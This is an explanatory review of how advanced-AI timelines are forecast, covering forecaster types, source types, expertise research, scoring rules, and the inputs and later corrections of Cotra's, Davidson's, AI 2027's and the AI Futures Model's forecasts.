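# Sources and Expertise in Forecasting Advanced AI

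## Who forecasts advanced AI, and what counts as a source or as expertise

Forecasting advanced AI means estimating when machines will reach a stated level of ability. Such an estimate is called an "AI timeline" and can be a single year or a probability spread over many years. For most forecasters, the level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the work people do at least as well as they do, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes timelines that moved over five years from mid-century towards the near term. It also calls the methods behind those timelines immature. Language models largely drafted the review, and the named researchers checked it.

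Forecasters draw on research papers, company reports, blog posts and one another. It is unclear whether reading peer-reviewed research, or being able to do it, improves their forecasts. No known study tests this directly, and much of the indirect evidence depends on who counts as an expert and what counts as a good forecast.

### The forecasters

Machine learning researchers publish work on systems that learn from data. Survey teams usually find them through author lists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues. A typical paper at these venues concerns one method or dataset, and writing it doesn't require a view on when general AI will arrive.

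A smaller group of researchers does aim at general AI, and has held its own conferences since 2008. They have thought about the question for longer, but people who think general AI is out of reach are less likely to spend a career on it, so the group's optimism may be part of why its members joined.

Staff at AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind see models before the public does, but they also have money and reputation at stake. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of these companies expect AGI within one to four years.

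Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators identified the first of them in tournaments that an American intelligence research agency launched in 2011. The term's meaning has since become looser. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), recent studies often use "superforecaster level" to mean the combined answer of a panel of expert forecasters, which is harder to beat than the average panel member.

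Professional AI forecasters work mainly on AI timelines or the data behind them. For example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report Biological Anchors estimated when developers could afford the computing power that various comparisons with the brain suggest advanced AI would need. These forecasters and the people who discuss their work on forums, in newsletters and on forecasting platforms make up the AI forecasting community. Futurists, such as the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, write about long-run technological change in general, and the older collections of AI predictions list them separately from AI researchers.

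The groups overlap. A company scientist who publishes at a leading conference is also a machine learning researcher, and a survey of authors will count her as one. Any comparison between groups therefore depends partly on how the people making it defined each group.

### Their sources

| Type of source | What it contains | Who checks it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed paper | A result that a conference or journal has accepted | Other researchers in the field |
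| Preprint | A paper made public before or without review | The authors; the hosting site screens it lightly |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems and comparing them over time | Its makers, and reviewers if they submit it as a paper |
| System card | A developer's own report on the capabilities and risks of a model it releases | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
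| Survey | Answers from a defined group, such as conference authors | The survey team, and a journal if they submit it |
| Forecasting platform | Probabilities from many users on questions with written rules for settling them | Nobody checks single forecasts; the platform scores them later |
| Forum or blog post | Arguments, models, commentary | The author; readers respond afterwards |
| Private information | Unreleased results, conversations with insiders | Nobody outside the circle |

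Forecasts of advanced AI mostly appear in the less formal rows of this table. Sarma and colleagues found the literature on AGI forecasting predominantly in organisations' blogs, online forums, prediction platforms and self-published analyses, with little in indexed academic journals. Cotra's report, for example, shaped expectations in research, industry and government without being published in a journal. But an unreviewed forecast can still draw on peer-reviewed research, so how much of that research a forecaster uses is a separate question from where the forecast is published.

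Publishing practices in machine learning blur the distinction between the top two rows. Researchers publish mainly at annual conferences and less often in journals. They often post a preprint of a new result, usually on the server arXiv, around the time they submit the paper to a conference. The organisers assign it to several reviewers, typically three or more, who score it without seeing the authors' names. The authors reply to the criticisms, the reviewers discuss the paper, a senior researcher known as an area chair recommends a decision, and the programme chairs make the final decision. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, has a submission deadline in May, announces decisions in September and meets in December. The big conferences reject most submissions, and researchers commonly revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference.

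Preprints circulate during review, so a forecaster who follows the field closely will often have read a result, and adjusted to it, months before a venue accepts it. Journals can take longer still. Grace and colleagues ran their survey in October 2023, posted a preprint in January 2024, and published the journal version in October 2025. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described the survey as the most recent large-scale expert survey, so anyone quoting the reviewed figures then was quoting opinions more than two years old.

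### Knowing a field and forecasting it

Domain expertise is knowledge of a subject, and forecasting skill is the ability to put good probabilities on what will happen. The best-known evidence that domain expertise may not bring forecasting skill comes from Tetlock (2017), *Expert Political Judgment*, first published in 2005. For some twenty years, Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts in politics, academia, business and journalism, inside and outside their own subjects. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the total at more than 82,000 predictions.

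For each question in Tetlock's study, experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent. According to Jason Collins's review, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically held a doctorate and had on average twelve years in their field, yet they barely beat a rule that gives each outcome a one-third chance. Neither experience nor working within their own speciality made a difference, though the latter raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Simple rules that project the recent past forward did better than the experts.

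Berkeley undergraduates, whom Tetlock used as a stand-in for unsophisticated forecasters, did much worse than the experts, though commentators mention this less often. Together, the results suggest that some familiarity with a subject helps a good deal and that further depth adds little, although the two groups surely differed in more than knowledge. Better experts differed from worse ones in their style of thought. "Foxes", who combine many small considerations and revise readily, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere. When events surprised them, foxes shifted their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount that probability theory prescribes, and hedgehogs by 19 per cent.

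The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock was too hard on the experts. Tetlock asked difficult questions, and Caplan argues that the experts' knowledge would have shown on easier ones. Tetlock also supplied the possible answers, which helps a random guesser by ruling out absurd forecasts, such as growth of a million per cent. Jason Collins adds that the experts were filling in a survey with little at stake, probably off the top of their heads. But he finds it hard to see why that would make them no better in their own fields, where they might have had models to use, than in others.

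The questions also concerned politics and economics. A researcher who trains models may know more about next year's models than any specialist knows about next year's election, so the results do not automatically apply to AI, but they are a reason to measure subject knowledge and forecasting ability separately. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this distinction, calling their own respondents "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock credited political experts with asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, and faulted only their forecasts. If the same is true of AI researchers, they may be most useful to a forecast as a source of questions and arguments, with someone else setting the probabilities.

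### Doing research and talking about it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, distinguish two kinds of domain expertise: contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, and interactional expertise, a full command of the field's language without the ability to do the work. They argue that a person can reach complete understanding through immersion in specialists' talk, and that this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. They also make a stronger conjecture, which they invite others to try to refute, that no test using language alone could distinguish the two kinds of expert.

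Collins's main example is himself. He has studied gravitational wave physicists since 1972 without being one. *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (Harry Collins, 2018) describes two trials in which he answered technical questions without looking anything up. In one, physicists tried to pick out the real physicist from two sets of answers, and Collins did better than the physicist. In the other, markers graded his answers nearly as high as those of a panel from the field, and clearly above those of physicists from other fields. Both trials tested one man after decades of fieldwork, so they show that interactional expertise is attainable, but not how often people attain it.

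On this account, reading alone does not give someone interactional expertise. *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2015) uses Collins and Evans's term "primary source knowledge" for what a person learns from a field's papers without contact with its researchers. Such a reader has the vocabulary but is more likely to misjudge which papers matter and which are out of date, because specialists settle much of that in conversation. Collins and Evans add that interactional expertise probably fades or becomes distorted without continued contact.

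In these terms, a forecaster who follows machine learning only through preprints has primary source knowledge, however many she reads. If she also spends years talking with researchers, she can acquire interactional expertise. For contributory expertise, she would need to do research herself, as some professional AI forecasters do, for instance by building benchmarks. The line between interactional and contributory expertise is not sharp. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, admit that they cannot say which side peer reviewers fall on, since reviewers work through language but clearly contribute to the field.

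Some people doubt that being able to discuss a field can replace working in it. A reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* argued that a physicist from another speciality would referee a gravitational wave paper better than a sociologist fluent in the subject, because the physicist has handled data and instruments. The same worry applies to forecasters who have never trained a model but must judge whether a result will hold up.

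These categories also can't settle who forecasts well. Harry Collins defines an expert as someone whom a specialist community has socialised, whether or not that community is right. He counts predicting inflation with econometric models as an expertise, even though economists argue fiercely over whether it works. A person can thus be a full expert in his sense and still forecast badly, so finding good forecasters requires checking people's forecasts against what happened.

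### Keeping score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a forecaster gives 70 per cent to each of ten events and seven of them happen, she is well calibrated at that level. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when his political experts were 90 per cent confident, they were right about 70 per cent of the time, so they were overconfident. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A weather forecaster in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days can announce 30 per cent every morning and be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone which days will be wet.

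The Brier score captures both qualities. It is the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. In practice, the gaps between groups look small. On ForecastBench, a set of questions mostly unrelated to AI, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a score of 0.145 for the general public's median forecast and 0.111 for that of superforecasters. Someone who put 62 per cent on every outcome that occurred would score about 0.145, and someone who put 67 per cent on each would score about 0.111.

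The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The same 80 per cent forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 99 per cent to something that fails to happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a logarithmic score of 4.6. Raising the forecast to 99.9 per cent barely changes the Brier score but increases the logarithmic score to 6.9. The logarithmic score is infinite for a forecaster who was certain and wrong.

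Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The slope of that expression in *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*, where the expected score is lowest and therefore best.

### What cannot be scored yet

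These scoring methods don't work on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because no agreed event has settled the question. A passed deadline gives only a little information. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, a forecaster who gave it a 10 per cent chance by then gets a Brier score of 0.01, and one who gave it 2 per cent gets 0.0004. That gap is far too small to rank them. Even the arrival of AGI would be only one event, which is too few to measure a forecaster's calibration.

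Researchers therefore score forecasts on shorter-term questions, such as the top result on a benchmark by a given date or a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 narrower tasks, including building a payment-processing website from scratch, and the pooled answers implied at least an even chance that AI could do several of them by 2028. Such questions resolve soon enough to produce a track record. However, Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an event without precedent, such as the arrival of general AI.

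A forecast can still be tested for consistency. In his opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* (2005), Tetlock expects good judges to hold beliefs that match the world and fit together. The survey by Grace and colleagues shows how hard consistency can be. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should lie close together, but the pooled forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

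Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between the HLMI and automation forecasts. The wording may have influenced respondents, or respondents may see less connection between tasks and jobs than the definitions imply. Also, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the automation question followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The gap is not limited to one sample, because it has exceeded sixty years in all three rounds of the survey since 2016.

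The same label can also have different definitions in different surveys. When Sarma and colleagues discuss this 69-year gap, they define HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it sets a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. Combining the date from one survey with the definition from the other would produce a forecast that nobody in either survey had made.

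## What influential AI forecasts cite

Four forecasts come up repeatedly in discussions of AI timelines: Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report (2020), Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023), the timelines supplement to the scenario AI 2027 (April 2025), and the AI Futures Model, which replaced that supplement in December 2025. Each is a mathematical model, so a reader can check where the numbers that determine its result came from. Few came from peer-reviewed papers. More came from preprints, data that companies and research organisations published themselves, and the forecasters' own judgement.

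### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparing it to the processing power of a human brain, the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, or the computation in the whole history of evolution. She then projected how much computation the biggest developers could buy each year as hardware got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms became more efficient. Her forecast is the year when that amount exceeds the amount needed. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median was around 2050.

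Cotra relied on a report by Joseph Carlsmith, her colleague at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, for the brain's processing power. The foundation published the report itself in 2020. Such estimates differ by orders of magnitude, depending on what counts as computation in the brain.

Cotra also estimated how much data a network of that size would need, by combining machine learning theory with experimental results. The main experimental work on this question in 2020 was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI. They found that a language model's error falls smoothly and predictably as its size, data and computation increase. The paper appeared as a preprint in January 2020 and never went through a journal or conference. Dario Amodei, a co-author, was also one of Cotra's two technical advisers, though she stresses that her conclusions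 are her own.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a peer-reviewed paper that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, corrected the preprint. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using ten times the computation to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Cotra's calculation depends on this relation between model size and data, but the peer-reviewed result was published two years after her report.

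Other inputs could not have come from the literature. Cotra had to weight her hypotheses by judgment, because no experiment could have supplied the weights. She put 65 per cent on three versions of the hypothesis that a neural network comparable to the brain would be enough, 25 per cent on the other biological comparisons, and 10 per cent on the possibility that all of them were too low. She also had to judge how much companies would be willing to spend decades into the future.

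Cotra called the report a work in progress and made it public to get feedback. Sarma and colleagues found thoughtful critiques of it but no systematic attempt to reproduce its results. In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate earlier, to about 2040, and analysts who later used newer trend data in this type of model got central estimates around 2030.

Forecasters who supply a model's inputs may not accept its output. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's numbers with those of participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest. With the participants' numbers, Cotra's model gave earlier dates for transformative AI than the participants gave when asked directly. The participants evidently had reasons for their timelines that the model left out.

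### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson adapted Cotra's framework to estimate how quickly AI would go from doing some of people's work to doing all of it. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, his main result was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year.

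The speed comes from a feedback loop. AI that can do part of the research improves chips and algorithms, which makes better AI affordable sooner, and the better AI then does more of the research. To model this loop, Davidson needed estimates of the computation required for full automation (drawing on Cotra's approach), the future cost of hardware, and how quickly training becomes more efficient. He also had to estimate how easily, and how far, AI can replace human researchers. Sarma and colleagues say these last assumptions dominate the result. In 2023 there was almost no data to base them on, because AI was doing little research.

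*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, from the AI data and research organisation Epoch AI, lets anyone enter other values and see what changes. Epoch AI also wrote the model's code and ran the simulations for Davidson's report. The model is unusually easy to inspect as a result, but Epoch AI's work is not an independent replication because it was a partner in the project. The model also keeps Cotra's assumption that enough computation, as estimated by comparison with the brain, will produce general AI, which nobody has demonstrated.

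### How METR measures a time horizon

AI 2027 and the first version of the AI Futures Model start from a measure of what AI systems can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in March 2025 in the preprint *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues.

METR first has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take from a few seconds to many hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures:

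P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. A system with a 16-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, however long the system itself takes.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the timelines supplement to AI 2027, reports that METR's 80 per cent horizons are about one fifth as long as its 50 per cent horizons. On METR's fitted curve, a system with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour would complete about 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and about 20 per cent of five-hour tasks.

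The human times have weaknesses too. Lifland and Jurkovic point out that the people METR timed were competent but not always experts in the task, and did not know the codebase. On real problems from METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally worked on it. A system with a one-hour horizon may therefore match what a newcomer does in an hour, which an established employee could do in a few minutes. Systems also do worse on "messier" tasks, which give less clear feedback. Jurkovic estimated that for tasks under an hour, performance on the messier ones lagged about 15 months behind performance on the tidier ones.

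METR has revised its figures more than once. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time of the 50 per cent horizon at 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023. A correction in March 2026, described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut is about a third of a doubling, so at the 89-day rate models would reach any given horizon about a month later, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties.

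METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds 50 per cent of the time, METR needs enough tasks that the system usually completes and enough that it usually fails. Very long tasks are scarce, partly because each one takes days of skilled people's time to calibrate. Once a system succeeds on most of the suite, its estimated horizon depends largely on a handful of long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

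Forecasters nonetheless want to know when systems will be able to do a month of work, or about 167 hours, based on a working year of 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings. This takes about 300 days at a doubling time of 89 days, 440 days at 131, and 700 days at 207. The 207-day doubling time is close to the roughly seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025. Requiring 80 per cent reliability, with the fivefold difference above, would add 2.3 doublings, or between 200 and 480 days.

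This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it starts at the limit of what METR can measure and assumes that the trend continues smoothly past it. But it shows how much the answer depends on which years are used to measure the trend, since the same source gives answers more than a year apart.

### AI 2027's timelines supplement

AI 2027, a scenario by members of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. The group's *Beyond The Last Horizon* responds to the criticism that they rely too heavily on extending straight lines. It calls such a line "a great place for a forecast to start" and gives METR's as an example. AI 2027 came out on 3 April 2025, 16 days after METR's preprint, which had not had time to go through conference review.

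Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. Such a system could do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, and do it 30 times faster. The company could run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5 per cent of its computing budget. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed estimates. Jurkovic was then a part-time intern at METR.

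Lifland and Jurkovic's first method extends METR's trend from the measured 15-minute time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80 per cent reliability. METR's preprint gave doubling times of 7 months for 2019 to 2025, 3.5 months since 2024 (based on a few data points), and 2.5 months on a different benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic weighed these estimates and settled on 4.5 months.

Jurkovic and Lifland had to judge what time horizon a superhuman coder needs, and they disagreed widely. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80 per cent interval from one month to 1,200 years. Starting from 15 minutes, reaching Jurkovic's median takes about 10 doublings and reaching Lifland's takes about 16. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that would be just under four years for Jurkovic's and about six years for Lifland's.

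Their model did not keep the doubling time constant in every run, however. Lifland gave 45 per cent, and Jurkovic 40 per cent, to a "superexponential" trend in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for endless doublings is then finite:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this path, AI reaches a horizon of any length in less than 45 months. It meets Jurkovic's requirement in about 29 months and Lifland's in about 37, so an eightyfold difference between the requirements changes the date by only eight months. The choice of curve affects the date more than the horizon METR measured or the horizon the forecasters thought necessary.

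The second method starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven realistic research-engineering tasks, described in a November 2024 preprint. The forecasters fitted a curve to the best AI scores so far on five of the tasks, which suggested that systems would match the best humans in 2026. They then used their judgement to widen the range of dates. Next they listed what such a system would still lack, such as the ability to handle very large codebases, and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap.

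The forecasters drew on measurements for some of these gaps. For falling costs, they used Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance had been dropping by a median factor of 50 per year. Other estimates were close to pure judgement. To estimate how long AI would need to learn to work without clear feedback, Lifland guessed three ranges and had a language model multiply them, which gave 0.8 to 45 months. His median was 6 months, Jurkovic's was 3 and FutureSearch's was 18.

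All the forecasters had the same sources, but for this second method Jurkovic's median was 2027, Lifland's 2028 and FutureSearch's 2032. The published evidence was compatible with all three dates, and the five-year spread came from differences in the forecasters' judgement. After they adjusted for factors outside the models, their final medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033, respectively.

### The critique and the reply

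The first corrections came within weeks, in May 2025, when Lifland revised both methods after feedback from a reader, Peter Johnson. His median moved 18 months later for the first method and 15 months later for the second. The biggest change came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which used an assumption from Davidson's model. Lifland also made the probability of an accelerating trend rise with the time horizon and added uncertainty about how fast the trend accelerates.

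A pseudonymous writer, titotal, then published a long critique of the timeline model on the Effective Altruism Forum. It focused on how little evidence supported the shape of the curves, especially the accelerating one. titotal also objected that the RE-Bench curve depended on a guess about the highest possible score, found that the RE-Bench forecasts were inconsistent with the time-horizon forecasts, and complained that a graph the authors had shared on social media misrepresented their model.

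The forecasters agreed that the graph was not close to a typical model run in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, and apologised. They liked the analysis of the inconsistency, and said that dropping RE-Bench from the model might be right. They also agreed that the maximum score was a guess, but argued that using it was better than fitting no curve. By their figures, moving that maximum by 0.25 points shifts the date by about half a year.

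They also withdrew one of their arguments for an accelerating trend, which was that companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training them. A shrinking delay lets public models catch up with internal ones, so public progress looks faster than progress inside the companies. They had taken the shorter delay as a sign of the opposite, that the true trend was steeper than the public one.

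In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added further corrections to the page. An error in their code had overstated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, shifting the model's median by about nine months. Lifland had also made a reasoning error when he estimated the cost and speed gap at 6.9 months. Correct reasoning would have given 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there is not enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

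Public criticism therefore served some of the purposes of peer review, and some of it appeared sooner than conference reviews could have. But it came after the forecast had spread, and nobody was required to check the code before publication.

### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues published the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It forecasts the arrival of the "automated coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's first version used METR's time horizons to set the level of capability needed for an automated coder.

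By mid-2026, the forecasters had become dissatisfied with that approach. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend should accelerate, which can change the predicted date enormously. The forecasters kept time horizons as one method and added two others, based on coding speed-up and company revenue. Each forecaster chose their own weights for the three methods, and they gave speed-up the most.

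The speed-up method uses an estimate of how much faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. A factor of 1 means no help, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

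The current speed-up of 2 is a compromise between very different sources. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. If Kokotajlo had kept his other numbers, the result would have been about 44 months with METR's lowest figure and about 13 months with Anthropic's.

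The main source for the doubling time is again Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. This implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters adjusted the figure to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model at the time was well above the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the pace was slower.

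The forecasters accept that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the speed-up, but argue that this would not distort the doubling time much unless the bias had been growing. That holds if people exaggerate by a constant proportion, which is uncertain because they can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Sarma and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial by METR in which experienced developers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

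Revenue is easier to count, but it is only loosely linked to capability. The forecasters found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. They then had to guess how much revenue an automated coder would bring in and how fast revenue growth would slow. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but they assumed its current growth rate was five to sevenfold a year.

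Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the parameters for all three methods, which feed into the same model of AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried not to look at results while choosing values, but Lifland saw the output of the simple speed-up model before he set his.

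The final forecasts also depended on judgement. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60 per cent. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, and he now thinks his adjusted median of 2030 looks better than the model's December 2028.

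### The inputs compared

The table lists the inputs that most affect each result. The third column gives the status of the source when the forecaster used it, since some preprints pass review later.

| Input | Source | Peer-reviewed when used? | Measurement or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cotra, 2020** | | | |
| Brain's processing power | Carlsmith's report | No | Judgement, informed by neuroscience |
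| Data needed for training | Learning theory; scaling experiments | In part; Kaplan and colleagues' paper was a preprint | Measurement, extended far beyond its range |
| Weight on each biological comparison | Cotra | No | Judgement |
| Future spending, hardware prices and algorithms | Cotra's projections | No | Judgement about past trends |
| **Davidson, 2023** | | | |
| Computation needed for full automation | Cotra's approach | No | Judgement |
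| How far AI can replace researchers | Davidson | No | Judgement |
| **AI 2027, 2025** | | | |
| Current time horizon | METR's preprint | No | Measurement |
| Doubling time | METR's preprint | No | Measurements, weighed by judgement |
| Horizon needed; shape of the trend | Lifland and Jurkovic | No | Judgement |
| Date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench | METR's scores | No | Fitted curve, widened by judgement |
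| Fall in the cost of AI | Epoch AI's price data | No | Measurement, adjusted by judgement |
| Remaining gaps | The forecasters | No | Mostly judgement |
| **AI Futures Model, 2025–26** | | | |
| Time horizons | METR's published results | No, for the newest models | Measurement; the level needed is a judgement |
| Current coding speed-up | METR study; Anthropic survey; Greenblatt's estimate | No | Measurement, self-report and judgement combined |
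| Growth of the speed-up | Anthropic surveys; colleagues' views | No | Self-report, adjusted by judgement |
| Revenue | Company figures | No | Measurement; future growth is a judgement |

Machine learning research matters to all four forecasts. Without scaling experiments, there would be little reason to forecast from computation, and METR's and Epoch AI's measurements are research too. But research mostly supplies the starting points and recent trends. The forecasters themselves judge how much capability is enough and whether a trend will continue, and those judgments shift the forecast dates by years.

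The four forecasts also share much of their material. Davidson built on Cotra, Lifland took an assumption from Davidson when he revised the AI 2027 model, and two of the people behind AI 2027 later built the AI Futures Model. If an early assumption is wrong, the later forecasts may well share the error, so four similar dates would not be four independent pieces of evidence.

### Two reviews and their reference lists

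General reviews of the evidence draw on a wider range of sources than the forecasts do. The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, reviews AI capabilities and risks and was written by a large group of researchers under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It covers far more than timelines, and much of its reference list is technical research. Asterisks in the list mark works published by AI companies and preprints whose authors mostly work for them, so readers can see which claims rely on the companies' own word. The asterisks don't indicate whether a work was peer reviewed.

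RAND's 2026 review covers a narrower subject, and its reference list is more mixed and has no such marks. Sarma and colleagues cite about 170 distinct works, about 30 of them as journal or conference papers, about 20 as arXiv preprints, and 4 as posts on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, two closely linked discussion sites. Most of the rest are company announcements, reports from research organisations and think tanks, books, news articles and newsletters. The journal and conference papers deal largely with surveys, benchmarks and the economics of earlier technologies. For all four of the forecasts above, the source cited is a forum, an organisation's website or a newsletter.

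Such a count understates how much of the material has passed peer review, because people often keep citing a preprint after a conference has accepted it. For example, RAND lists *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo as a preprint, although NeurIPS published it in 2023. Forum posts matter more than their number suggests, because one of the four is Cotra's report, which the review discusses in several chapters.

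RAND's review calls for some care as a source because of how it was produced. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 drafted it from the lead researcher's outlines between October and December 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that the drafts sometimes gave wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and cited papers that did not exist. Every co-author then checked every reference, and the review went through RAND's usual quality assurance. Sarma and colleagues also thank Cotra and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts they assess, for comments.

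The review still repeats a finding about past AI predictions that later work has shown to be mistaken. Checking that a reference exists is easier than checking that its claim is correct. The researchers say their review is not systematic, which would mean searching the literature by fixed rules and reporting what they left out. They relied on their own knowledge of the field to decide which works mattered, much as the forecasters did in choosing their inputs.

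## Whom and what forecasters say they rely on

A reference list records what a forecaster chose to cite, which may not be what changed her mind. Most people with a view on AI timelines never publish such a list. To find out what forecasters rely on, researchers have to ask them or read the reasons they give for their forecasts.

### Whom forum users deferred to in 2022

In October 2022, Sam Clarke asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong who they deferred to on AI timelines, meaning whose forecasts they adopted, wholly or partly, in place of their own analysis. Clarke recruited respondents through a forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022). The survey was open to anyone, and 91 people responded. They named who they deferred to most, second-most and third-most, and many named themselves because they relied on their own view.

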